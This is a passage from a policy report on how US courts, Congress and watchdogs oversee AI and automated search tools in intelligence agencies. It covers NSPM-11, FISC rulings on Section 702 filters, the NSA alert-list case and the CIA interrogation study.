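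Nguyen notes that NSPM-11 changes who tests AI models. Under Biden, companies could volunteer their most advanced models for testing by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency. NSPM-11 moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a condition of contracts. Those agencies can test a model on real intercepts, which a civilian laboratory usually could not. But they also want to use the model, so they have more reason to accept a doubtful result.

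### Who controls a model after the government buys it?

NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on, or prevent its use, without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help oversight, because an agency would know when to retest a model.

The clause also affects companies that want to limit what their models do. Before NSPM-11, Anthropic had refused to drop two limits from its Pentagon contract, one barring the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and the other barring its use in domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, as Nguyen recounts.

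Anthropic challenged the government in court, with mixed results. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

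Vendors are awkward overseers because they see little of what agencies do on classified networks, have their own commercial interests, and answer to nobody the public elected. The Pentagon's wish to control its own tools is therefore understandable, especially if soldiers might lose access to a system during a battle. But a contract can forbid a use that the law has not yet addressed, and a vendor can object publicly when the government wants to remove that limit, which few people inside an agency can do.

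Agencies now have to consider ending contracts with uncooperative companies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, highlights the order to end agreements with firms that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. It is unclear whether asking for limits on surveillance would count. The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to the two essays assumes that firms would meet this standard if they repeatedly limited the government's use of their AI. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

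According to Nguyen, the dispute did not settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide what AI may lawfully do. He wants Congress to put both the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the rules on assurance into law. That would help most if lawmakers also specified what makes a search by software unlawful. ExecutiveGov reports that the House intelligence committee's bill for fiscal year 2027 would expand both AI spending and oversight powers.

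NSPM-11 also tells agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly, so that they don't depend on one. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House. Having several models makes it easier to drop one that performs badly. It also requires more testing, because models can differ in how often they cite invented sources or in what probability "likely" stands for in their output, and each model may change several times a year.

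### The director's second job

ODNI is mainly responsible for enforcing ICD 505. Its director, Jay Clayton, a former federal prosecutor and chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, took office on 3 August 2026. In ODNI's *Jay Clayton Sworn In As Director Of National Intelligence*, he promised "proper oversight, transparency, and accountability". On 4 October, Trump also put him in charge of the White House's AI task force. Trump said it would coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

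*US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the new role covers domestic technology and economic policy. Two weeks after the appointment, Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington for leading the task force, which focused on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026).

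The two jobs could help each other, because Clayton can learn from analysts how models fail in practice and raise those failures with the people who built them. They could also conflict, because he now has to press companies whose products his agencies need. He may also not have enough time for both, since the law makes the director responsible for the community's AI policies and requires each one to be reviewed or revised every year.

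ODNI may also have fewer people to do the work. Before Clayton arrived, Bill Pulte spent about six weeks as acting director and repeatedly cut staff. Defense One (2026) reported that Pulte said in July that a fifth round of cuts was complete, but did not disclose whom it affected. The public therefore does not know whether the cuts reached the offices that receive waivers, run the model registry and review privacy risks.

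Trump's task force is called the "Super Intelligence Force". An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains in *What's In A Name?* In an October press release, the NSA (2026) called its AI Security Center the "Super Intelligence Security Center". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, but the official term also covers a program that translates email. A search for the missing governance policy therefore needs to include both names.

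The government now asks AI companies to accept outside audits, which ICD 505 does not require of intelligence agencies. On 3 December the White House said that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). An agency that uses one of their models to judge what a ship is carrying can still audit that use itself.

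## How does the surveillance court oversee searches made by software?

When US agencies search Americans' communications, both their own auditors and a court are supposed to check their work. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978 to decide whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance. Its judges work in secret and usually hear only from the government. They oversaw automated searches long before chatbots existed, and more than once they learned late what a program was actually doing.

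### How the court reviews Section 702

In a traditional case, a FISC judge considers one target at a time. The government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. Under Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, the judge approves the rules for a whole programme instead, and the agencies choose the targets. There were about 349,800 targets in 2025.

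The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the court certifications, each covering a broad subject for up to a year, along with three sets of procedures. Targeting procedures limit collection to foreigners whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad. Minimization procedures govern how long agencies may keep information about Americans and whom they may give it to. Querying procedures govern how staff search what they have collected. The judge checks all three against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

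In the invented centrifuge case, the NSA could target the shipping agent's email account if he were a foreigner living abroad. It would then collect his emails to a customer in Ohio without a warrant for the customer. An analyst who later searches the database for the customer's email address is making a U.S.-person query.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), dated 18 March, sets out the test for such a search. The person running it must intend to find foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find some, and design it to avoid retrieving other material. FBI staff must write down their reasons and normally get a lawyer or supervisor to approve the search first. At the NSA, the general counsel's office must approve any U.S.-person term before an analyst uses it to search the content of messages.

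The court can appoint outside lawyers or technical experts, called amici curiae, to argue points that the government might not raise. It appointed two lawyers for the 2025 review, which it had to finish within 60 days. The court sometimes refuses government requests. In February 2025 it rejected the NSA's and CIA's querying and minimization procedures for a new certification on drug trafficking, because they did not make clear that information about an American must be necessary to protect the country, not merely related to that purpose. The agencies rewrote the procedures, and the court approved them in April.

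A judge can more easily find a fault in a written procedure than find out whether anyone follows it. To check compliance, the court depends largely on reports from the Justice Department's National Security Division, which depends in turn on the FBI. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) reported in October 2025 that the division's lawyers had no independent access to the FBI's search systems. They received weekly logs from the FBI and asked staff about anything unclear. If a program runs a search that is missing from those logs, the lawyers will probably not know to ask about it, and the judge will not hear of it.

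### The law has gone but the surveillance continues

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress did not extend it before its expiry date. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection continued because the law's transition rules keep any order or authorization in force on that date valid until it expires. The court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March 2026, and it keeps its power to oversee that surveillance and to compel companies to cooperate. The Brennan Center for Justice, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

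After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally have to seek a separate order for each target. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA's director asked Congress to restore the law. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, wanted the law restored before the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant requirement for searches about Americans, opposed renewal without major reforms.

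Supporters hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Demand Progress and 26 other groups sent a letter opposing that plan on 12 November, as announced in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a 4 December article on a community news site, reports that the question was still open on 18 November and mentions no later decision.

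The warrant proposals concern queries about Americans, so their effect would depend on what counts as a query. If an agency's software can find an American's messages without running what the law defines as a query, a warrant requirement would not cover that search.

### The NSA's alert list

In 2009 the court faced a serious problem with automated searching in a different programme. Since 2006 it had allowed the NSA to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The records showed which numbers had called each other and when, but not what anyone said. Before searching them for a number, the NSA needed a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the number was linked to certain terrorist groups.

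The NSA also had an alert list of telephone numbers. Every day a program compared incoming records with the list and notified analysts of any matches. The agency told the court that the numbers on the list had met the suspicion test. In January 2009 the Justice Department informed the court that most had not. According to Judge Reggie Walton's order of 2 March 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in mid-January had met the test. The NSA had been checking the other 15,900, or 89 percent, against Americans' records without the suspicion that the court required.

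The NSA explained that some of its staff had thought the test applied only to searches of archived records, not to newly arriving ones. Walton wrote that this reading of the court's orders "strains credulity". The agency's director, Keith Alexander, also said the description was false because the people who wrote and reviewed the reports to the court had not shared an understanding of the terms in them, and because there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

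Walton then made the government seek the court's approval for each number, except when there was an immediate threat to life. The court lifted that requirement in September 2009, after the NSA had reviewed the whole system.

The alert list was simple enough that a competent engineer could have described it in a page. A system in which a language model decides what to search for next would be harder to describe accurately to the court. Its engineers might know which databases it can reach but be unable to predict which searches it will run, and an update could make their description wrong a month after the judge read it. A judge could reduce the risk of an inaccurate description by requiring the system's builders to sign it along with the lawyers, and to report any change in what the system can search.

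### The FBI's participants filter

The next case involved a menu in an FBI system whose name the government has redacted. Users could select a case file or a foreign target's account and see a list of the people who had communicated with that target. The list sometimes also showed how often each person appeared in the results. A user could pick one of these "participants" and read their messages.

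The National Security Division eventually concluded that choosing a participant searched the raw data for that person's account. If the participant was American, the user had run a U.S.-person query without typing a name, though the step may have seemed much like sorting a spreadsheet.

The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) reports that the Justice Department discovered the tool in August 2024. It adds that the FBI did not count these searches, record the reasons for them or obtain the required approvals, and that nobody audited them. The government was still investigating the tool in September 2024, when the court ordered it to report further. The division gave its conclusion in February 2025. The FBI switched off the filter and promised to notify the court before using it again.

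Nobody knows how many of the searches were improper. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the division lacked the historical data it needed to check them and was still asking the FBI what records existed. Many of the searches may have been justified, but nobody can confirm this without the missing data. For example, an agent investigating a terrorist would naturally want to read messages to someone in the United States, and a lawyer might well have approved the search.

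None of the sources describes the filter as AI, nor two other automated functions that judges and overseers had trouble with in the same review. The first was an FBI alert that marked some items as empty to help staff manage their work. It wrongly marked some emails that had no body text but did have information in the header. Deletion software could treat any marked item as one that a person had reviewed, and so keep it longer than the rules allowed. The FBI turned the alert off in October 2024 but could not work out how much it had kept this way, because it could not tell automatic marks from other ones. The judge thought the harm to privacy was probably small, since such items contained little data.

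The second was an NSA system in which analysts could search Section 702 data with identifiers the agency already used for collection abroad under an executive order. That order defines foreign intelligence more broadly than the surveillance law does, so a search could meet the order's definition but not the law's. The government argued that its internal policies closed the gap, and that suspending the automated searches would significantly degrade the NSA's reporting. The judge was not fully persuaded and demanded more information, but let the programme continue.

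### What do the audited error rates measure?

The judge also reported high compliance among the searches that auditors had reviewed. Reviews at 17 FBI divisions found that 171 of 19,364 queries run between August 2023 and October 2024, or 0.9 percent, broke the querying standard. A separate audit of 4,732 searches that FBI staff had identified as U.S.-person queries found that 31, or 0.66 percent, broke it. Results varied by division, and one accounted for 46 of the 171 errors with only 396 queries.

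These figures are much better than the FBI's earlier ones. DOJ OIG puts the rate at about 9.4 percent for the queries that the Justice Department reviewed in 2021. Since then, the FBI has stopped including Section 702 data in searches unless the user asks for it, and has required users to give written reasons before a search about an American. Both changes probably helped. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) notes that at least three people now review every U.S.-person query that the FBI identifies.

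The phrase "that the FBI identifies" matters because the auditors worked from records of queries, and searches made with the participants filter did not appear as queries in those records. Suppose FBI staff used the filter for 5,000 U.S.-person searches over the period of the second audit, and 10 percent of them broke the standard. Including these searches would add 500 errors to the 31 and raise the error rate from 0.66 to about 5.5 percent. If the unrecorded searches broke the standard at the same rate as the recorded ones, the error rate would not change. The 5,000 and the 10 percent are invented, and the FBI cannot supply the real numbers.

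The same gap affects the totals. The FBI reported 119,383 U.S.-person queries in 2022 but only 5,518 in 2024. Much of that fall is probably real, but the Brennan Center is right that the 2024 figure is incomplete. The rules may also encourage staff to avoid queries, which require a form, a written reason and a lawyer's approval. Justice Department officials told PCLOB of anecdotal evidence that some FBI staff were reading through Section 702 data by hand instead. A tool that finds the same messages with one click and no form would appeal to those staff, even if nobody built it to avoid the rules.

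### The secret opinion of March 2026

On 17 March 2026 a FISC judge reportedly approved the programme for another year and again objected to filtering tools. The government had not published the opinion by early December, so the public knows about it only from press reports, leaked talking points and statements by members of Congress.

Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* relies on two anonymous sources for the judge's approval of the procedures, and on one of them for the judge's concerns about tools that the FBI, NSA and other agencies use to sift raw data. The outlet also obtained unclassified talking points, which confirm that the court thought the government's approach to certain technical capabilities "could present deficiencies" and that the government had until 16 April to correct the problem or appeal. The public record does not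 show which it did.

The New York Times gives the most specific account. It reports that the judge found that narrowing a foreign target's messages to those involving a particular American effectively turns the search into a U.S.-person query, and ordered the agencies to redesign their tools. Nextgov/FCW could not confirm this. The Brennan Center, summarising the Times and the Washington Post, adds that the FBI had been using a second filter similar to the one it switched off, this time apparently with the Justice Department's agreement. It also says that the NSA and CIA had similar tools.

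Senators who can read the opinion have said little about its contents. Wyden, who was asking colleagues to vote against any renewal that lacked reforms, told them in June that the opinion describes serious abuses and put the details in a classified letter. According to the Congressional Research Service, the intelligence committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, and its senior Democrat, Warner, asked the government to publish the opinion within 15 days. The service had found no published version by 22 June.

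If the press accounts are right, the disagreement in 2026 was more about law than concealment. The government could argue that an analyst who has lawfully retrieved a target's messages learns nothing new by sorting them. The judge reportedly answered that the analyst ends up with what a search for an American's name would have produced, so the same protections should apply. The judge's view fits the purpose of the rules better, since an American's privacy does not depend on whether an analyst used a search box or a menu. But it could slow routine work, because an analyst who sorts a target's inbox by sender would need a lawyer's approval before opening some of the folders.

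### Who counts the queries when software chooses them?

In 2018, Congress defined a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" raw communications of or concerning Americans that an agency has collected under Section 702. The definition covers both the contents of messages and "noncontents", such as who wrote to whom. The agencies' own procedures, which PCLOB quotes, define a query in almost the same words but include all Section 702 data, whoever it concerns. A "term" generally includes a keyword or an identifier, such as an email address.

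Suppose an NSA analyst asks an AI system, "Who has the shipping agent been talking to, and what about?" The system may take several steps to answer this one question.

| What the system does | Is it a query? | What the rules would require |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches the agent's messages by searching for his address | Yes, but about a foreigner | A foreign intelligence purpose and a factual basis |
| Lists the people who appear in those messages | Probably not, if it only reads what it has fetched | Probably no separate record |
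| Searches the database for the Ohio customer's address | Yes, a U.S.-person query | A record, a statement of facts and a lawyer's approval |
| Picks out the customer's messages from those it has fetched | Disputed, but reportedly yes under the 2026 opinion | The same, if it counts |
| Finds messages with a similar meaning to the analyst's question | Unclear, because there may be no "term" | Unclear |

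The last row describes a common text search method, which converts the analyst's question into a list of numbers representing its meaning and retrieves the messages whose numbers are closest. An analyst could ask for "buyers in Ohio who seem nervous about export rules" and receive only the customer's emails, though the question names nobody. A U.S.-person term has to be reasonably likely to identify a specific American. An agency could argue that such a description doesn't meet that standard, even though this search returned only one American's emails.

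The test for a proper query is also hard to apply, because it requires "the person conducting the query" to have a purpose and know specific facts. The analyst had a purpose but did not know that the Ohio customer existed. The system found the customer's address, but it is not a person who can vouch for the facts behind the search. To solve this, the system could stop before the third step, show the analyst the address, and wait until the analyst has written a reason and a lawyer has approved it.

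The FBI already has a similar rule for batch jobs, in which a user runs many queries at once with a single justification. PCLOB gives the example of 50 telephone numbers from a terrorist's phone. Each number must meet the standard separately. If two fail, the FBI's overseers treat all 50 queries as noncompliant. Between 2019 and 2021, bad decisions about batch jobs produced tens of thousands of noncompliant queries. The FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches in 2021 and for all of them in September 2023, and reviewers have found only a few noncompliant ones since. An AI system that searches for every contact of a target is in effect running a batch job, so it would make sense to treat the search as one.

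The law requires the agency that runs a search to record each U.S.-person term it uses. Software can do this more reliably than a tired analyst, but someone must first decide which of its steps to record. The safest place to log them is the database itself, which can record every request it receives, whichever program sent it. Such a log should have recorded the searches made with the FBI's filter, even though its users thought they were only sorting. It would miss the fourth step in the table, because by then the system has already fetched the messages and sends no new request. To cover that step, the agency would also have to save the analyst's question and the system's answer.

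Even a complete log of searches needs accurate labels. In a quarterly report from December 2024, the government counted 2,275 U.S.-person queries by the FBI. It also reported that staff had wrongly recorded 56 searches as not involving an American and 261 as involving one, 113 of them deliberately during system tests. An email address often doesn't indicate its owner's nationality, so an AI system would make both kinds of mistake too. It could repeat one wrong assumption thousands of times, such as that anyone who writes in Persian is a foreigner.

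The number of searches could also overwhelm the reviewers. If 200 analysts each asked five such questions a day, and the system searched for three Americans each time, it would run 3,000 U.S.-person queries a day. It would pass the FBI's 2025 total of 7,413 on the third day. Agencies would then have to hire many more lawyers, let software approve other software's searches, or limit what the system may search for. ICD 505 provides for guidance on using AI with information about Americans, but none appears to be public.

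### Does each search need a warrant?

The FISC judges whether the programme as a whole is reasonable, not whether each search satisfies the Fourth Amendment by itself. A federal trial judge in New York took the opposite view in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a lawful permanent resident arrested at an airport in September 2011 on his way to Pakistan.

Hasbajrami pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists and received a 15-year sentence. He was already in prison when the government revealed that some of its evidence came from earlier surveillance under Section 702. According to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026), the trial court let him withdraw his plea but refused to exclude the evidence, and he pleaded guilty again while keeping his right to appeal. The appeals court held that the government could collect an American's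 messages without a warrant while targeting a foreigner. But it thought that searching those messages later was a separate event that had to be reasonable in its own right, and it sent the case back for the trial court to examine the searches.

The trial court then became the first to hold that such searches presumptively need a warrant. It accepted an exception for foreign intelligence, but required the government to show that getting a warrant would have hindered its work. The judge found that the exception did not apply because the searches about Hasbajrami had spanned many months with no sign of an emergency. He still allowed the evidence, because the agents had followed court-approved procedures and could not have known in 2011 that they needed a warrant. The Intercept (2025) dates the ruling to December 2024, while the Congressional Research Service dates it to February 2025. A second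 appeal was pending in March 2026.

Officials object that a warrant requirement would stop them from following up early leads. They often search for an American's name as a first step, before they have probable cause, and sometimes because the American may be the victim of a foreign hacker. The objection is serious where speed matters, although the main proposals in Congress allow for emergencies. Supporters of the requirement reply that without it the government can build up a store of Americans' messages and search it whenever it likes.

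Under the trial court's approach, every search is a separate constitutional event, so an AI system that runs 40 searches to answer one question would create 40 events, and a judge would need to know about each of them. Under the FISC's approach, the judge needs a reliable account of how the system behaves overall. Such an account has been hard to get, as in the cases of the alert list and the participants filter.

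### Errors in the government's applications

If Section 702 is not renewed, more surveillance will depend on individual applications, in which an official swears to the facts about a particular target. The judge normally hears only the government's side, so the facts need to be right. Since 2001 the FBI has required agents to support every factual statement in an application with a document kept in a Woods file, named after the FBI lawyer who devised the procedure.

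In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The inspector general then sampled 29 other applications about Americans or US residents to see whether the problem was wider. The FBI could not find the Woods files for four of them. The other 25 all had apparent errors or inadequately supported statements, with an average of about 20 per application.

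The final audit, in September 2021, identified more than 400 failures to follow the Woods procedures in the 29 applications. The Justice Department and the FBI reported 209 errors to the court and considered only four of them material, meaning they could have affected the judge's decision. The small number of material errors is somewhat reassuring, but the people who judged materiality worked for the department that made the applications. The FBI also found that Woods files were missing or incomplete for at least 183 of more than 7,000 applications since 2015.

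An AI-derived claim could pass a Woods check and still be wrong. Suppose an application states that software has identified the target's voice on an intercepted call. The agent puts a printout of the match in the file, and a supervisor confirms that the application agrees with the printout, but nobody checks whether the software was right. Because the target is rare among the voices searched, most of the matches could be false. Software that wrongly matches one voice in 1,000 would produce about ten false matches from 10,000 stored voices.

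A judge could therefore ask how many people the software compared, how often it errs on recordings of similar quality, which version produced the match, and what other evidence points to the target. The judge could also ask for the recording and have a linguist listen to it. The court can appoint an amicus with technical expertise to suggest such questions. Doing so would be most useful the first time an agency relies on a new kind of system, but would be too slow for every application.

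### Can a defendant challenge the machine?

Most people under foreign intelligence surveillance never learn of it. A defendant has a right to know if prosecutors plan to use evidence from it, but the notice can be incomplete and come years late, as Hasbajrami discovered. If an AI system ranked someone as suspicious and the FBI then gathered ordinary evidence against them, such as bank records, the defence might see the records and never learn of the ranking.

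Even defendants who receive notice rarely see the application. If the Attorney General states that disclosure would harm national security, the trial judge reviews the material privately. In 2014 a Chicago judge ordered prosecutors to show such material to Adel Daoud's defence lawyers, who had security clearances, but an appeals court reversed the order. A trial judge with no technical help would have to find any weakness in a voice match without the defence lawyers, who have a reason to look for one.

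Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would help in open trials. The existing Rule 702, which is unrelated to Section 702, requires expert testimony to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Prosecutors could try to avoid that test by presenting a program's output without an expert. Rule 707 would apply the same test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. The rule is not in force and, on the normal timetable, could not take effect before 1 December 2027.

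Under Rule 707, a prosecutor who wanted a jury to rely on the voice match would have to show that the software worked reliably on recordings of that kind. The rule would not cover a match that appeared only in a secret application, since the rules of evidence generally do not apply when a judge decides whether to authorise a search. It also would not apply if investigators used the software only to decide where to look and prosecutors never mentioned it at trial.

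## What can Congress and independent watchdogs see?

If software secretly flags someone, that person may never be able to challenge the flag in court. Members of Congress and inspectors general can ask about it without waiting for a trial. They can also ask whether an intelligence assessment, such as one of a ship's cargo, was sound, which the surveillance court does not decide. But most of what they learn comes from the agency whose judgment they are checking.

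### How the intelligence committees work

The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976, after an investigation led by Senator Frank Church uncovered decades of abuses, including spying on Americans. The House created its own a year later. By law, the agencies must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities. Members receive classified briefings, question officials in closed hearings, and can demand documents.

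The committees also help control the agencies' money. Each year they write an intelligence authorisation act, which approves spending and sets rules for the agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) puts the main budget request at $81.9 billion. A classified annex contains the details, and its schedule of spending has the force of law. A committee could therefore refuse money for an AI system that an agency would not explain.

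To use that power, members need to know what they are paying for. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that the House intelligence bill for 2027 cites "opaqueness" in some budget documents. According to the bill, a significant amount of funding does not appear in the documents that justify the budget. Agencies have had to produce audited accounts since 2014, but only one has passed an audit without reservations.

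Each committee has only a few dozen staff to cover 18 organisations. Any senator may read the classified annex under the committee's rules, but most have little expert help understanding it. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit notice to eight congressional leaders.

Even committee members can have trouble raising a concern. In May 2026 Senator Ron Wyden proposed two changes to the annex because of activities that troubled him. The chairman, Tom Cotton, ruled that Wyden had missed the committee's deadline, and the majority upheld the ruling 9 to 8. Wyden wrote that he had submitted the changes five days before the meeting and was not allowed to discuss the activities. Outsiders do not know what those activities were or whether they involved AI.

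Agencies sometimes ignore a legal duty. Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of Defense to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later the group did not exist, and the intelligence community had been "unresponsive to repeated congressional inquiries", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The committees then ordered it again, with a 30-day deadline.

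### What it took to check the CIA's claims

The best-documented case of a committee checking an agency's statements concerns the CIA's secret detention of terrorism suspects after September 2001. Interrogators used harsh methods such as waterboarding, which simulates drowning, and the agency told policymakers that these methods had produced life-saving intelligence. It briefed only the chairman and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee on these methods until September 2006, when the other members got their first briefing on the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the programme.

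In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations. Its director, Michael Hayden, let Senate Intelligence Committee staff read cables about the sessions instead. The staff found that the interrogations had been much harsher than the CIA had described. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study the whole interrogation programme, although its Republican members later withdrew.

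Staff went through a collection of more than six million pages of CIA records. The committee approved the study in December 2012 and published a summary of about 500 pages two years later. The full study, of more than 6,700 pages, is still secret.

The staff examined 20 successes that the CIA had often credited to the harsh methods, and concluded that the CIA's account of every one was wrong in important respects. For example, the agency had credited the methods with helping to identify José Padilla, an American accused of plotting to set off a radioactive bomb. The information came from a detainee, Abu Zubaydah, who according to the cables gave it to FBI agents in April 2002, more than three months before the CIA began waterboarding him. The CIA had also said that it held fewer than 100 detainees, but the staff counted at least 119.

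In its June 2013 reply, the CIA admitted serious failures in running the programme and some inaccurate statements, but denied that it had systematically and deliberately misled anyone. It argued that Abu Zubaydah had already undergone sleep deprivation when he gave the information about Padilla. More generally, it maintained that detainees subjected to the harsh methods gave useful intelligence, and that nobody could know whether they would have given it without them.

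The CIA and the committee's Republicans also objected that the staff had not interviewed the officers involved. The committee said a criminal investigation had prevented this, and that it had used interviews the CIA's inspector general had already recorded. The objection is fair for disputes about what officers intended, which cables can leave out, but it matters less for questions such as whether a detainee spoke in April or August.

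Staff could check the CIA's claims because officers had written cables at the time. An AI system might leave no comparable record. If an agency keeps only the finished report, nobody can later find out what the model retrieved, what it wrote first, or what an analyst changed.

Another weakness of a briefing on an AI system's successes is that the agency would choose the examples. Suppose 5 percent of a drafting tool's judgments lack support in their sources. The agency could still truthfully show a committee 20 supported ones. If staff instead picked 60 at random, they would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one unsupported one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), provided they could recognise it. The agency would have to keep a complete list of the tool's judgments for staff to sample from and let them open the sources.

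### The search of the committee's computers

The committee's staff did their research in a building leased by the CIA, on a network the agency had set up. The committee believed that the CIA had promised to stay out of the staff's part of the network. On the network, staff found drafts of an internal review prepared for Leon Panetta, who had been the CIA's director when the study began. Senator Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chairman, said the drafts matched some of the study's findings.

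The CIA considered these drafts privileged and did not think it had given them to the committee. In January 2014, CIA employees searched the committee staff's part of the network to find out how the staff had obtained the drafts. A CIA lawyer also reported the staff to the Justice Department for a possible crime.

When Feinstein made the dispute public in March, CIA director John Brennan denied that the agency had hacked Senate computers. In July the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly gained access to the staff's files, and that the report to the Justice Department relied on inaccurate information. Three of the five had not been candid when questioned. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders. The Justice Department declined to pursue either side, and a review board appointed by Brennan recommended no punishment, partly because the CIA and the committee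 had never clearly agreed on the rules.

The inspector general could settle much of this because his office had access to the employees and the computer records, and the committee did not. The same problem could arise if committee staff tested a classified AI model on an agency's network, because the agency could read their prompts and see what they suspected. The staff would need a written agreement beforehand on who may look at the prompts.

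### What current law requires on AI

The main law on AI in the intelligence agencies is section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code. It requires the testing standards and agency chief AI officers described earlier. According to the text that PolicyRisk reproduces, the Director of National Intelligence must also set policies on when agencies should retrain or retire a model, how they should audit it, and what documents auditors should receive.

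The policies must cover other systems that a change to a model could affect. If the NSA replaced the program that translates the shipping agent's email, for example, a CIA drafting tool that used its translations might start making different mistakes. The director must also set minimum documentation requirements for AI that agencies buy, and for any artificial data used to train it.

An inspector could learn a lot from these documents. But the law does not give Congress a separate right to see them, and it does not require agencies to send Congress their test results. The committees would have to rely on their general right to information and know what to ask for.

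In December 2025, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) added a duty to track how well AI performs. In their explanatory statement, the committees say agencies should at least record where a model's data came from if that information is readily available, keep testing the model in real-world conditions, and set conditions for retiring it. But they call this their "view", so an agency could treat it as advice.

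The act also requires the intelligence community's chief information officer to identify, by 18 December 2026, the AI systems that agencies could most easily share. The list could show overseers where one faulty model might mislead several agencies, but the act does not require anyone to send it to Congress.

A separate provision may be more useful to people flagged by software. The FBI must tell several committees within 30 days if it materially changes its policies or procedures for the terrorist watchlist, including how it adds people. If it began adding names based on an AI system's score, it would probably have to report the change. The FBI must also report each year how many Americans and US residents are on the list and which agencies nominated them, but it doesn't have to include whether software suggested their names.

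### The objectivity survey and the training

*Senate Report 119-51* explains the Senate Intelligence Committee's proposal that every intelligence agency survey its staff on analytic objectivity and send the results to Congress. Congress kept the survey but changed the requirements. The official in charge of analytic standards at ODNI must now survey the whole intelligence community every year. The NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, NGA, and the intelligence offices of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security must also run their own surveys at least once a year for two years.

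The CIA is not among the five agencies, but the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity* already requires the CIA's ombudsman to run a yearly survey. The five agencies' surveys must ask whether staff see bias or politicisation, which products are most prone to it, and whether staff reported their concerns. The act does not require the agencies to send Congress the findings, but the explanatory statement directs them to.

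None of the survey's required questions mentions AI. An analyst who thought a model's output leaned towards convenient conclusions could still report this as bias, and an agency could easily add a question about AI. A survey would not reveal an error that no analyst had noticed.

The training provision also survived. Annual training on ICD 203 must now be a separate course and teach analysts how to report bias or other breaches of the standards. ODNI's yearly report to Congress on complaints must list each product that drew a complaint. A committee could ask for those products and check whether AI helped write them. Both requirements will expire in December 2027 unless Congress extends them.

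In the same act, Congress repealed what may have been a more useful requirement, that ODNI brief the committees every year on its reviews of finished products. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of Responsibilities Relating to Analytic Integrity* record the repeal. ODNI must still carry out the reviews and may choose to share the results. Complaints are a poor substitute for the briefings, since people complain only about faults they have noticed.

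### Two bills for 2027

The Senate intelligence committee approved its intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027 by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026. The House intelligence committee approved its own by voice vote on 20 July, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by 5 December. Negotiators may still change a lot, since last year's act passed in mid-December as part of the annual defence bill. They dropped the House's plans for open-source intelligence from last year's act.

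| Subject | Senate bill | House bill |
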